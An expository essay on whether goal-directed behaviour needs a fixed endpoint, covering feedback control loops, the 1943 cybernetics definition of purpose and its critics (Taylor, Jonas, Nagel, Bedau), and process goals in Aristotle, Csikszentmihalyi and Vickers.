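# Does goal-directed behaviour need a fixed endpoint? Process goals and changing reference values in feedback models

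## Feedback loops, reference values and the question of a fixed endpoint

In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes on course, a negative feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats and cruise controls work this way, as do the body processes that regulate temperature and blood sugar. The founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, proposed that feedback also explains purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), the essay that launched the idea, defined a goal as a "final condition" that the behaving thing reaches.

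The proposal addressed the old puzzle of how a goal can direct behaviour when it seems to lie in the future and the future cannot cause what happens now. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, call the explanation probably the most important innovation of cybernetics. In a feedback loop, the wanted value already exists, as the position of a dial or a signal in a nerve, and the present difference between it and the measurement drives the action.

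Few people dispute that a feedback model works for a thermostat. They disagree more about whether it works for people, who go for walks without a destination and change their goals while pursuing them.

### The parts of a loop

The household furnace is the standard teaching example, and Gene Franklin, David Powell and Abbas Emami-Naeini open their engineering textbook with it, in the chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*. A *sensor* in the thermostat measures the room temperature. The sensed temperature is the *controlled variable*, which the loop keeps close to a *reference value*, or set point, chosen on the dial. A *comparator* subtracts the sensed temperature from the reference value to give the *error*. The error governs the *output*, here the furnace and the heat it delivers. The *disturbance* is everything else that changes the temperature, such as heat leaking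 through the walls or an open door.

In the textbook's example, the night temperature is 50°F and the thermostat is set to 55°F. At six in the morning the set point rises to 65°F. The error jumps to about ten degrees, the gas valve opens, and the furnace heats the house until the room is slightly above 65°F. Then the furnace shuts off, the room cools to slightly below the set point, and the furnace lights again. The temperature keeps cycling around the set point as long as the system has power.

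A feedback loop controls what its sensor registers, which may differ from what its owner cares about. Franklin and colleagues point out that if the thermostat is in a living room with a roaring fire, whoever is working in the study will be cold. They also pass on a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory whose job was to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee keeping the reading down by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

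The loop also needs no information about the disturbances it counteracts. Gary Cziko illustrates this with a car's cruise control in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*. The device senses only the car's speed and cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a trailer. If the driver has set 65 miles per hour and the car is doing 70, the error is −5 and the throttle closes a little. If the car slows on a climb, the error turns positive and the throttle opens. A human driver who watches the speedometer and works the pedal completes the same loop with different parts, although no one can set a driver's reference value by pressing a button.

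An introduction to perceptual control theory published by the theory's international association (IAPCT, 2022) identifies the reference signal and the disturbance as the two things that act on such a loop from outside. The theory, begun by the engineer William Powers, applies control theory to living things. A furnace that comes on at six in the morning may be responding to a cold wind or to someone turning up the thermostat, and it behaves the same way in both cases. This makes it harder than it looks to tell from behaviour alone that a goal has changed.

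Feedback is more than a tendency to settle into a stable state. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when nudged and, like a heated room, reaches the same state from many starting points. According to Heylighen and Joslyn, the difference is that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would otherwise be lost. Without heating, a house in winter drifts towards the outdoor temperature.

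### A loop with a constant reference

A few lines of arithmetic show what "reaching the goal" amounts to in a loop of this kind. Suppose a heater adjusts its heat in proportion to the error, which is simpler to follow than a furnace that switches on and off. Write p(t) for the sensed temperature at step t, r for the reference value, and k for the gain, the fraction of the error that the heater corrects at each step:

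p(t+1) = p(t) + k[r − p(t)]

Let the gain be 0.5, the reference value 20°C and the starting temperature 12°C.

| Step | Sensed temperature | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 0.5 |

Subtracting both sides of the equation from r shows that the new error is (1 − k) times the old one, so the error after t steps is 8 × 0.5^t. The error halves at each step and in theory never reaches zero, but after ten steps it is below a hundredth of a degree, which is close enough for any practical purpose.

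The result also depends on the gain, k. With k = 1 the heater closes the whole gap in one step. With k = 1.5 it overshoots, and the errors run 8, −4, 2, −1, so the temperature still settles (assuming the device can cool as well as heat). With k = 2.5 the errors run 8, −12, 18, and the loop drives the temperature further from 20°C at every step. A feedback loop can therefore have a definite reference value and never get near it.

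If someone opens a window at step 3 and the room drops from 19°C to 13°C, correction starts again under the same rule, and the error goes from 7 to 3.5 to 1.75. The equation has no term for the fact that the room was nearly warm a moment ago, or for being "done".

A steady disturbance has a more interesting effect. Suppose the room loses one degree per step to the cold outside:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k[r − p(t)] − 1

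The temperature stops changing when the correction equals the loss, which happens when half the error is one degree. The room therefore settles at 18°C, 2 degrees below the reference value. This remaining error keeps the heater supplying one degree per step, which holds the temperature steady for as long as the weather lasts.

Real devices of this simple kind also leave a gap, usually a much smaller one. In the cruise control that Franklin and colleagues analyse, a 1 per cent slope would slow a car without feedback by 5 miles per hour. Feedback cuts this to about a twentieth of a mile per hour, a reduction by a factor of 101. But the car now runs slightly slow even on the flat, at a little over 64 miles per hour for a setting of 65. Where the shortfall matters, engineers commonly set the reference above the speed they want.

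Even a feedback loop whose reference value never changes has no point at which its task is finished, and it runs until somebody switches it off.

### Endpoint, maintenance and process goals

Psychologists who use feedback models equate the reference value with the goal. Carver and Scheier write in *Goals and Behavior*, a chapter of their 1998 book on self-regulation, that the two terms are interchangeable "for most practical purposes". Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues (2006), in *Self-Regulation Processes and Health*, likewise treat the reference value as information about what a person desires or intends. This matters because it turns a question about goals into a question about what a reference value can be. Everyday goals come in at least three kinds.

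An *endpoint goal* is achieved and finished once a person brings about a certain state. Posting a letter is an example, because nothing is left to do once the letter is in the box. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* makes this idea precise for software agents. Under its "blind commitment" strategy, an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes that it has achieved it, and it cannot adopt a goal that it believes it has already achieved. A thermostat built on that rule would heat the room to 20°C once and then stop regulating the temperature.

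A *maintenance goal* is a goal of keeping something within limits, with no moment of completion. Keeping a houseplant's soil moist is one, since each watering only puts off the next. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the thermostat as another example and describes its goal as an acceptable interval of temperatures, which is often more realistic than a single number. Some maintenance goals call for action only after a limit has been crossed, and others call for action beforehand. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) illustrates the difference with a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. A reactive robot refuels once the level has dropped too low, while a proactive one avoids letting it drop that far. In *Discrepancy-Reducing Feedback Processes in Behavior*, Carver and Scheier describe much of what people do all day as extended maintenance.

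A *process goal* is a goal of carrying on an activity in a certain way, as distinct from arriving at its result. Two people waltzing want to keep in time with the music and with each other. The waltz does end, but the last bar is not what they are dancing for; if it were, they could skip to it. (Sport psychologists use the term more narrowly, for goals about technique, such as a swimmer's aim of keeping the elbow high.)

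The distinction between maintenance and process goals is not sharp. One could describe the dancers as keeping the gap between their steps and the beat close to zero, which makes waltzing resemble what a thermostat does. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that description captures what the dancers are doing or leaves out the point of it. Watching them does not settle the matter, since the same movements can serve different kinds of goal. Cziko gives the example of a Mr Smith walking down the street, who may be out for the exercise or on his way to buy a newspaper.

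### What "the goal changes" can mean

The word "goal" also blurs three different kinds of change, and some of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Heylighen and Joslyn use the example of a heat-seeking missile that swerves whenever its target aircraft does. The aircraft moves, but the desired relation between missile and aircraft, a distance of zero, stays fixed. The word "goal" can naturally refer to either, and Rosenblueth and colleagues use it both ways. They define a goal as a condition that involves another object, but later describe a machine homing in on a "moving luminous goal", by which they mean the lit object itself. An engineer could also describe the missile by its own position, with the aircraft's position as a changing reference value. Control of that kind is called *tracking*. Both descriptions fit the same flight, and the purpose the missile was built for is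 the same under either.

*Goal revision* is a change in the reference value of a goal that the agent still has. The thermostat's step from 55°F to 65°F is a revision, and so is a sales manager's decision to lower the year's target from 500 units to 400. In the worked example, suppose the householder turns the dial from 20°C to 17°C when the room has reached 19°C. The error goes from 1 to −2 although the room's temperature has not changed. The sensor and the correction rule stay the same, and the same equation now lowers the temperature to 18°C and then 17.5°C.

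*Goal replacement* is a change in which variable the agent controls. If the sales manager gives up sales for teaching, the manager monitors different things and compares them with a different reference value, a change that no adjustment to the target of 400 units would describe. Sometimes a person lets go of the old goal before finding a new one. Rasmussen and colleagues write that people who expect to fail tend to withdraw effort and may give up the goal itself. Sometimes a more urgent goal displaces the old one, which may return later.

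Which of these labels fits can depend on the level of goal one considers. If the manager wanted all along to do useful work, and concluded that teaching is more useful than selling, then a lower-level goal changed while the goal it served stayed the same. Cziko's Mr Smith has a similar choice when he finds his savings behind schedule. He can move his money from bonds into shares, or put off retirement from sixty to sixty-five. Either way, he is still trying to accumulate wealth. Anyone who says that a person's goal has or hasn't changed therefore needs to specify which goal they mean.

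### Two questions about goals

Asking whether goal-directed behaviour needs a fixed endpoint means asking two separate questions: whether a goal must be a state to arrive at, and whether it must stay the same while it guides action.

Whether a goal has an endpoint is separate from whether it changes. A commuter who sets out for the 8.10 train and decides on the way to catch the 8.25 instead has an endpoint goal that changed. A thermostat left at 20°C all winter has a goal that never changes and is never completed. The thermostat example shows that a goal need not have a moment of completion, but 20°C is still a state. A critic can therefore accept maintenance goals and still deny that a process, such as dancing a waltz, can be a goal.

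Rosenblueth and colleagues (1943) included a final condition in their definition of a goal. Critics of feedback models object that people do many things for the sake of doing them, and form or change their goals as they act. Control theorists answer that a reference value can be a rate, a pattern or a moving quantity, and that one loop can reset the reference value of another. More recently, *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) treats a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning a condition or set of conditions that a system tends to return to after a disturbance and can maintain only by continuing to spend energy.

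## The view that a goal is a final condition

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* grew out of a problem in gunnery. During the Second World War, an anti-aircraft shell took up to twenty seconds to reach the height of its target, by which time the aircraft could be two miles further on, as Malapi-Nelson explains in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict an aircraft's position from its earlier path. The device was unsuccessful, but according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the difference between their current state and an intended one. For a gunner, the intended state is easy to name: the shell bursts where the aircraft is at that moment.

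Rosenblueth and colleagues generalise from cases like this. They call behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as aimed at a goal. This goal is a "final condition" in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" with another object or event, in space or in time. A goal in this sense is a relation between two things, such as a torpedo touching a ship or a cat holding a mouse.

### How the 1943 essay classifies behaviour

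Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure, which lets them put machines and animals into the same classes. They define behaviour as any change in an entity with respect to its surroundings, then narrow it down by a series of divisions.

| Basis of the division | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the energy | Active: the object supplies it | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
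| Direction to a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Signals from the goal during the act | Feedback: a hand carrying a glass to the mouth | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Anticipation | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a stimulus |

The word "final" matters most in the second division. Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is made for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but there is "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives", and its hands pass twelve and keep going. A gun is not purposeful either, because people can fire it at random as well as aim it, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. The torpedo is purposeful because its own mechanism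 steers it to the ship.

The third division is less tidy. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for nerve impulses from its eyes to correct the movement, so the essay classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Yet it also states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feedback". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the essay uses "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the frog merely sets off the strike, whereas signals from a target ship keep correcting a torpedo's course. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour of the torpedo's kind, which is controlled by the error. They define the error as the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

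### Goals that are not stationary

A final condition can move. The essay allows for a goal that "is not stationary" and recommends continuous feedback particularly for that case, since a device that aims once and then doesn't track its target will miss if the target moves.

A machine that continuously corrects its aim to follow a moving light may overshoot by more each time, like the heater with too high a gain, until it misses altogether. Wiener asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients behaved like this when they tried to pick up a pencil. Nahas recounts that Rosenblueth immediately said yes, and that doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it after injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The essay therefore includes the hypothesis that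 the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Other animals and machines get ahead of a moving goal by predicting its path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, because the cat has to predict only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to predict the stone's path as well, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. A bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because it can judge distance from scent but not time. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in being able to make predictions of a much higher order.

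In all these examples, as with the heat-seeking missile, the target moves but the relation that would count as success stays the same. Tracking of this kind is compatible with a completely final goal. The essay has no example of goal revision, such as a cat that settles for chasing the mouse out of the kitchen, or of goal replacement, such as a cat that forgets the mouse because a bird has landed nearby. It states that people select a purpose when they act voluntarily, but it does not explain how they select it.

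### What a final condition explains

One advantage of the definition is that it explains why a movement can count as an error. The tremor patient's hand swings from side to side, as a pendulum does, and this is an error only because the glass was supposed to reach the mouth. Without mentioning that condition, someone could describe the movement in full detail but could not call it a failure.

A final condition also explains why very different movements can count as the same action. People reach for a glass from the left or the right, sitting or standing, and their muscles contract in a different sequence each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that people do not command these contractions one by one. A person selects the purpose, and "the reaction follows automatically". They use this to explain why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary action, because an experimenter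 who stimulates the motor region of the brain triggers an output but not a purpose.

Finally, this view lets an outsider investigate purpose. In their 1950 reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a human driver. A bystander could study either car by noting whether it swerves when the man does. Rosenblueth and Wiener admitted that "may be interpreted" is a vague phrase for a definition, but they thought it distinguished purposeful machines, such as torpedoes, from purposeless ones, such as roulette wheels, well enough to be worth keeping.

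### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor was not persuaded. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published his *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder, all in the same issue.

Some of the objections concern wording. Taylor notes that under the essay's definition of behaviour, a motionless object "behaves" if things around it are moving. The essay also does not define "correlation". Taylor observes that the word ordinarily covers any two things that stand in a mutual relation, including the two hands of a clock. That is awkward in an account meant to exclude clocks, but the account excludes them because they have no final condition, so this objection does not undermine the exclusion.

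Malapi-Nelson reports a more damaging example, a torpedo that a ship tows by a rope fixed to its nose. If a wave knocks the torpedo sideways, the rope pulls it back into line, and it eventually hits the ship. So it reaches a final condition and the rope corrects its deviations on the way, yet hardly anyone would say it has a purpose. The 1943 classification excludes this case because purposeful behaviour has to be active, and the energy that moves this torpedo comes from the ship.

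Taylor also objects to the definition's requirement that there be another object or event for the behaving object to be correlated with. Nahas summarises the problem with the example of King Arthur's knights, who searched for the Holy Grail although it did not exist. An embryo develops towards an adult form that does not exist yet. Even the torpedo fits the definition badly, because its aim is presumably to destroy the ship, and the ship's destruction is not an object in the sea that the torpedo could approach.

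How serious this is depends on where one locates the goal. In the 1943 essay the guiding signals come "from the goal", so if the Grail is missing, there are no signals to direct the knights' behaviour. A thermostat avoids that problem because its dial already holds the wanted temperature, and something in the knights' heads could do the same. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* argues similarly that past experience, not a future event, guides someone looking for misplaced car keys. This rescues the feedback model but departs from the original definition, because the goal is no longer a relation to an outside object that a bystander can point to.

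Goals that exist but are never reached cause a different difficulty. The definition requires only that behaviour be directed to a final condition, so a torpedo that misses can still be purposeful. But suppose it then runs out of fuel and sinks, so that its actual final condition is lying on the seabed. If the goal is whatever state the process ends in, the torpedo has succeeded, and no process could ever fail. If the goal is hitting the ship, something must make that the goal, and the obvious answer is that the people who built the torpedo wanted it to hit ships. Taylor argued that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Hans Jonas, a later critic, likewise held that cybernetics cannot make sense of failure.

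The puzzle is older than cybernetics. Taylor's rejoinder cites the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who discussed a nearly identical theory in 1917 with the same examples of thermostats and steam-engine governors. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry observes that people say a process has a tendency whenever its later phases differ from its earlier ones in some remarkable way. We say that a slowing body "tends" to rest because rest strikes us as a new condition. A state evidently has to be more than final and noticeable to count as a goal.

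### The reply and the rejoinder

Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded little. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper, including the statement that a system may reach a final condition, and they treated several of his objections as merely verbal. Malapi-Nelson thinks their best point was that Taylor relied on a Newtonian picture of causes, while they were writing about complex systems in which causes do not act in a simple line. That point may help with the worry that purpose and mechanism are incompatible, but it does not help with the Grail example, where the difficulty of stating what the goal is remains under any physics.

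Nahas notes that the reply does make one change, which is to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful. Its examples are a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This change undermines the answer to the towed torpedo example. A magnetic field pulls a compass needle round to north, much as the rope pulls the torpedo to the ship. If the needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why the torpedo does not.

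In the rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had clarified the theory and accepted the criticism that his first paper had offered no alternative. He now proposed explaining purpose by desire and belief: an agent wants something and believes that acting in a certain way will bring it about. This accounts for the Grail example, because people can want things that do not exist. Taylor used "belief" broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him, for example, had believed that it would hold him, even though he had never thought about it.

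But the proposal loses some of what made the 1943 definition attractive, because a bystander who sees a car swerve cannot see any desire behind it. Taylor concedes that people usually infer other agents' purposes from their behaviour, so the bystander still needs some pattern of behaviour to look for.

### From a last state to a maintained one

Later philosophers who wanted such a pattern stopped looking for it in the way a process ends. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), examined how an organism's responses match varying circumstances so that the same outcome follows. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), emphasised that a goal-directed process can reach its goal by many routes. Ernest Nagel's version, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later papers, became the standard one. Bedau sets it out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* before criticising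 it.

Nagel's account gives two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to events that could keep it from that state. A woodpecker hunting for grubs shows both, since it can begin on any of several trees and moves on when one yields nothing.

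Bedau's example is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks, the water content of its blood rises, so the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less into the blood. When it sweats, the water content falls, so the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. The system is plastic, because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below, and persistent, because it responds to whatever disturbs the balance. This is a maintenance goal, because the water content hovers around its normal value for as long as the animal lives and never reaches a final state.

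The new account also handles the torpedo on the seabed better. Plasticity and persistence are capacities, and a system can have a capacity without exercising it on every occasion. A torpedo that misses a ship because its rudder jams would have hit it from many other positions and despite many smaller disturbances, so on this account its target is the ship, not the seabed. The account still fails for the knights, whose search is flexible and persistent but does not tend to produce any state that one could call having the Grail.

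### The marble in the bowl

Persistence and plasticity are too common to identify goal-directed behaviour. A marble that always rolls back to the bottom of its bowl passes both tests, so the bottom would count as its goal. A pendulum coming to rest also passes. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Nagel refused to accept that marbles have goals, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would then have the wrong goal. A broken thermostat that held a house at 8°C, for example, would count as aiming at 8°C. Another proposal, that a system is goal-directed when people take an interest in the state it settles into, faces two objections. There are presumably undiscovered living things whose goals interest no one, and caring a great deal about a marble does not give it a purpose.

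The remaining strategy is to add a further condition, on the hunch that marbles and pendulums are too simple to be goal-directed. Bedau tries six such conditions, some of which come from Nagel.

| Added condition | Why Bedau rejects it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, since temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
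| Restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | The blood system fails, since kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail, since their corrections match the disturbances |
| The same independence, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, since breaking the bowl destroys the balance |
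| No simple, direct causal link between disturbance and correction | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

The elaborate pendulum has a steel bob that hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet, in a chamber without gravity, and is coupled to a second pendulum. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature and so the length of the band. The causal links are very indirect, but it is still a pendulum. Bedau concludes that no amount of added complexity will give a goal to something that lacks one.

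Bedau himself argues that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it is of no value to anything. If the same marble and bowl were inside an animal, as an organ that helped it balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would roll exactly as before. The same would be true if someone used the bowl to test whether a table was steady. In both cases the behaviour would have a beneficiary, a being whose interests it promotes.

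Bedau's proposal is persuasive about the marble but less so about people. A smoker who drives around at midnight looking for an open shop is clearly goal-directed, yet the cigarettes are bad for him. One could reply that they satisfy a craving and so benefit him in some sense. But if getting what one wants is always a benefit, the desire already explains the behaviour and the appeal to value adds little. Bedau grants that the proposal needs clarification and qualification.

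The pendulum also differs from a thermostat in a simpler way. Nothing in the pendulum detects where the bob is, compares that with where it should be, and changes the magnet's pull accordingly. None of the six conditions mentions such a comparison, and requiring one would exclude the marble, the compass needle and the torpedo on the rope. But applying that requirement means knowing something about how a system works inside. Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to recognise purpose from inputs and outputs alone, and the equilibrium problem is good evidence that persistent and varied behaviour is not enough for that.

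### A standard of success

If comparison is what matters, the word "final" may add little. A variation on the 1943 essay's clock example shows the difference between comparing and having a final condition. An ordinary clock runs the same way whether it is right or wrong. A radio-controlled clock compares its reading with a time signal and corrects itself if it has run fast or slow. Neither has a final condition, since the hands pass twelve and carry on. The radio-controlled clock is therefore purposeless by the essay's first definition, but it fits the essay's account of teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by error, provided we replace "the final state" with a reference value.

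All the advantages of a final condition also apply to this clock. A reading two minutes fast is an error. The clock reaches the correct time whether it starts ahead or behind, and an observer can test it by moving the hands and waiting. These advantages depend on a standard that separates success from failure at a given moment, not on whether the clock will ever finish. The torpedo's job ends once it meets its standard by hitting the ship, while the clock has to keep meeting its standard for as long as it runs.

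## The objection that human activity often has no endpoint and that its goals change

A radio-controlled clock keeps to a standard without ever finishing, so feedback does not require an endpoint. But critics of feedback models have deeper objections. Some argue that people do many things for their own sake, and that describing these as attempts to reach a wanted value misses their point. Others argue that people often start without a definite goal, and find or change their goal as they act.

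The argument that activity often has no endpoint and the argument that goals change often use the same examples, but a person can accept one and reject the other. A monk who has sung the same psalms every morning for forty years sings them for their own sake, with no endpoint, and his goals have not changed. A committee that sets out to plan a bridge and ends up planning a tunnel has changed its goal, although it was working towards an opening day throughout.

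### Aristotle's test

In the *Metaphysics* (Book Theta, chapter 6), Aristotle separates movements from activities by asking whether someone who is doing a thing has already done it. Seeing and living well are activities, because someone who is seeing has already seen and someone who is living well has already lived well. Building a house and slimming are movements, because someone who is building a house has not yet built it and someone who is slimming is not yet thin. A movement is incomplete while it lasts and ends when it is completed, whereas an activity contains its own end, so it is complete at every moment and nothing about it requires it to stop.

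Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book X) illustrates movement with the building of a temple. Fitting the stones together is a different job from fluting the columns, and neither is complete without the rest of the temple. If the builders stop halfway, the temple is unfinished. Seeing has no stages that must be combined to complete it.

The test is harder to apply than it looks. Aristotle classes walking as a movement, because a walk goes from one place to another. But J. L. Ackrill pointed out in a 1965 essay on the distinction that anyone who is walking has already walked a little. Hearing, like seeing, should count as complete at every moment, but nobody has heard a whole symphony until it ends. It seems that the test sorts descriptions of behaviour, and that the same behaviour can fit two descriptions. For example, a woman at a concert is listening to music, which is complete at every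 moment, and also hearing Beethoven's Ninth, which takes over an hour to complete.

Kieran Setiya's *Midlife* (2017) revives the distinction with terms that linguists use for verbs. *Telic* activities, such as driving home or writing a report, aim at a state that finishes them. *Atelic* activities, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, have no such state, so people can stop them but cannot complete them. Unlike Aristotle, Setiya counts walking as atelic as long as the walker is not trying to get somewhere.

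Setiya is writing about the midlife crisis, not control theory. Setiya argues that people who care only about telic projects always have their satisfaction ahead of or behind them, and that each success ends something that gave their lives meaning. This comes partly from Schopenhauer, who thought that people suffer while they lack what they want and grow bored once they have it. Setiya does not recommend giving up projects. A parent finishes putting the children to bed at eight o'clock, but is also bringing them up, and can value that ongoing activity instead.

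Schopenhauer's gloomy picture fits the proportional heater described earlier rather well, because such a device acts only when something is lacking. It does nothing when the error is zero, and it runs steadily against the cold only because the room stays below the reference value. But when two people are waltzing exactly as they want, nothing is lacking, and they keep dancing. If they dance to remove an error, then either there is an error and their waltz is a kind of repair work, or there is none and they should be standing still.

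This is a serious problem for anyone who models dancers as if they worked like that heater, but it is a problem for feedback models in general only if every loop turns error into action by the same rule.

### Jonas on the word "final"

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas criticises the 1943 definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues of purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed to a final condition. Jonas asks what "final" means, and argues that if it means only the state in which motion stops, then death is the goal of life.

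The torpedo on the seabed raised a similar difficulty, but it had designers who could say what they had built it to do, and an animal has none. Jonas's conclusion follows unless "final" means something like "aimed at", which is the notion the definition was supposed to explain.

Jonas then turns to the "definite correlation" that the behaving object is supposed to reach with some other object or event. This phrase could refer to a single final relation or to a series of relations, as in activities that are ends in themselves. In a waltz, for example, the partners stand in a definite relation to each other and to the beat in every bar, and there is no good reason to single out their position when the band stops.

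Defenders of feedback models can use this point, since a machine could follow a series of relations. But the moon also passes through a definite series of positions relative to the earth, and nobody thinks it does so on purpose. The word "final" was meant to exclude cases like this, as it excluded the clock, so anyone who drops it needs another way to exclude them.

Jonas also objects that when a machine fails, it misses our goal rather than its own, and no rewording of the definition would answer this objection. If a torpedo misses a ship, something has gone wrong for the navy that fired it, but not for the torpedo. A patient with purpose tremor who spills a glass of water misses their own goal and stays thirsty.

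The psychologist Edwin Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, similarly denies that self-regulating machines literally regulate themselves, because people install the mechanisms and the machines "have no goals of their own". Nahas makes the more general claim that a goal has to originate in the agent that has it.

Jonas thinks machines have no needs. An organism has to keep taking in food and oxygen and turning them into itself to go on existing, whereas a machine exists whether or not it is running. He thinks cybernetics leaves this out because it describes animals only as things that sense and move, with nothing corresponding to hunger or fear. On this account, staying alive is an activity whose purpose is to continue.

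Jonas is right that a feedback loop does not explain whose goal it serves, since engineers can put the same arrangement of sensor and comparator into a torpedo. But this does not rule out a feedback model of human action, because loops can also be part of a creature that has goals of its own. For example, a feedback system regulates the water in a mammal's blood, and the animal suffers when that system fails. The question of whose goal a loop serves is also separate from the question of what form a goal can take. Someone who agreed with Jonas entirely could still ask whether people's goals are endpoints, processes or moving values.

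### The pianist and the mountaineer

Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura (2014), in *Emerging Goals and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, bring the point about activities into psychology in response to Carver and Scheier, whose theory treats goals as the reference values of feedback loops. They write that in many cases "it is the means that justify the ends". If an amateur pianist's goal were to finish a concerto, the pianist should play it as fast as possible. They think the goal of completing the concerto is a means to the enjoyment of playing it. Likewise, most mountaineers aim for the summit because they want the experience of climbing.

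This is plausible, although they support it by reflecting on the examples rather than by studying pianists or climbers. It also does not show that the endpoint plays no role. A pianist who stops ten bars early has not played the concerto, and climbers who turn back just below the summit are often bitterly disappointed. Climbers also choose which ridge to take and when to start based on the summit they want to reach.

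C. Thi Nguyen's *Games* (2020) calls this structure "striving play". People take up the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle, and there is no struggle to enjoy unless they sincerely try to win. An endpoint can therefore guide every step of an activity without being the reason for doing it.

Offering a shortcut is one way to find out whether someone is doing something for its result or for its own sake. A surveyor who needs a measurement from the summit will accept a helicopter ride, while someone who came for the climb will turn it down. Their different reasons can therefore show up in behaviour, even if the two act the same way while climbing.

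Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura also disagree with Carver and Scheier about why such activities feel good. Carver and Scheier link good feelings to rapid progress towards a goal. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura suspect that climbers are happy because they are meeting the challenge of the moment, whether or not they are nearing the peak quickly. They call the best of these experiences *flow*, and find that people report it when they rate both the challenge and their own skill as high. They associate high challenge and low skill with anxiety, low challenge and high skill with relaxation, and low ratings of both with boredom and apathy.

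The two theories also differ on effort. Carver and Scheier's theory implies that people who are doing better than they expected will ease off and attend to something else. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura doubt that a scientist elated by a solution that is rapidly taking shape would switch to another problem because this one was going so well. Their doubt seems reasonable for the scientist, but less obviously right for someone ahead of schedule with a tax return.

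Flow is still consistent with feedback models. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura say that flow activities provide clear moment-to-moment goals and immediate feedback, and that games and musical performances resemble cybernetic loops more closely than the rest of life does. A pianist, for example, hears the left hand dragging and corrects it. But they reject the idea that the pianist makes all these corrections to reach the last bar.

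### Vickers and the holding of norms

Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer and administrator who became a systems theorist, argued against explaining what people do solely by the results they intend. Such explanations leave out the continuing satisfaction of upholding a norm, which then looks like "a psychological anomaly called action done for its own sake" (quoted in Regev and Wegmann, 2012, *Revisiting Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering with a Regulation View*). Action done for its own sake seems anomalous only if we assume that all action is for the sake of results.

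Vickers argues in *The Art of Judgment* (1965) that wanting an apple means wanting to eat it, sell it, paint it or own it, each of which is a relation to the apple. Some relations, such as eating, are soon over, but he thinks that most human activity consists of carrying on relations that already exist, as when friends keep up a friendship or a firm stays solvent. *Vickers' concept of 'relationship-maintenance' as an alternative to 'goal-seeking' models of organisation* (2005) accepts that goal-seeking is a useful idea but calls it very narrow, and traces the difference between the two models to their different concepts of control.

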